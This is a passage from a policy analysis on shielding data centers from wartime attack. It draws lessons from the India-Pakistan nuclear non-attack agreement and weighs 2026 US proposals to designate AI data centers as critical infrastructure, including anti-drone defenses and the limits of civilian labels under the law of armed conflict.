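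Cyberattacks would need explicit rules. Mehmood proposes a separate ban on cyberattacks against Indian and Pakistani nuclear sites, even though the existing agreement already forbids "any action" meant to damage them. The need would be greater for data centers, because a rival would probably try cyberattacks before other kinds of sabotage.

The history of the agreement also shows why a weaker country might refuse to protect civilian compute. In 1994, and again in 1998 after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, India proposed extending the promise to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused. Its economy and conventional forces were much weaker than India's, many of its cities lay near the border, and its nuclear doctrine allowed for attacks on countervalue targets. In 1994 Pakistan asked India to pull back the troops, aircraft and missiles that threatened Pakistani cities first,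 and India did not respond favorably.

Iran would probably have a similar objection. Its threats against Gulf data centers give it influence over richer countries that it could not easily defeat, and a promise to spare civilian data centers would take that influence away.

The United States and China both have much civilian computing to lose, so a pledge between them is more plausible. The Indian and Pakistani experience suggests starting with short lists that each country chooses for itself, perhaps covering payments and hospital records. Each would still threaten everything else. Such a pledge would protect far fewer people than a ban on attacking data centers, but neither side would have to disarm, admit inspectors or reveal where its military software runs.

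### What a critical-infrastructure label can do

American proposals in 2026 have focused more on protecting data centers than on separating their users. In April, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged a House subcommittee to have AI data centers designated critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label*. In June, the American Security Project proposed making them the 17th critical-infrastructure sector. It also wants federal standards for their physical and cyber security, and an authority to coordinate their dependence on power and water.

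Designation as critical infrastructure would give the AI industry access to federal services, tools and resources, as CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains. It might also allow armed protection. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would let private owners of certain infrastructure use anti-drone weapons, including guns and nets. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centers could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security designated them as high-risk sites. Brookings cautions that such defenses are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

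Labeling a data center civilian would not change its status under the law of armed conflict, which depends on what it does for an army. The label also would not remove any military software or bind an enemy. Ukraine's foreign minister called his country's data centers critical civilian infrastructure in September, and Russia kept attacking them.

Designating data centers in advance could still make an attacker less likely to count only the military damage and misjudge the response. A government can use the designation to show that it would treat the loss of payments or hospital records as serious even if nobody died in the building. CSIS wants the United States to go further and adopt a policy of deterrence that protects data as well as life and health. A designation would be a clearer warning if it named particular services, because a label for the whole industry would cover both a video-streaming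 site and a national payments system.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute, quoted by the property news outlet Bisnow, wants governments to treat data centers as "national defense assets". That label may help secure funding for fences and air defenses, but an enemy could also cite it to justify attacking a data center that has no military customers.
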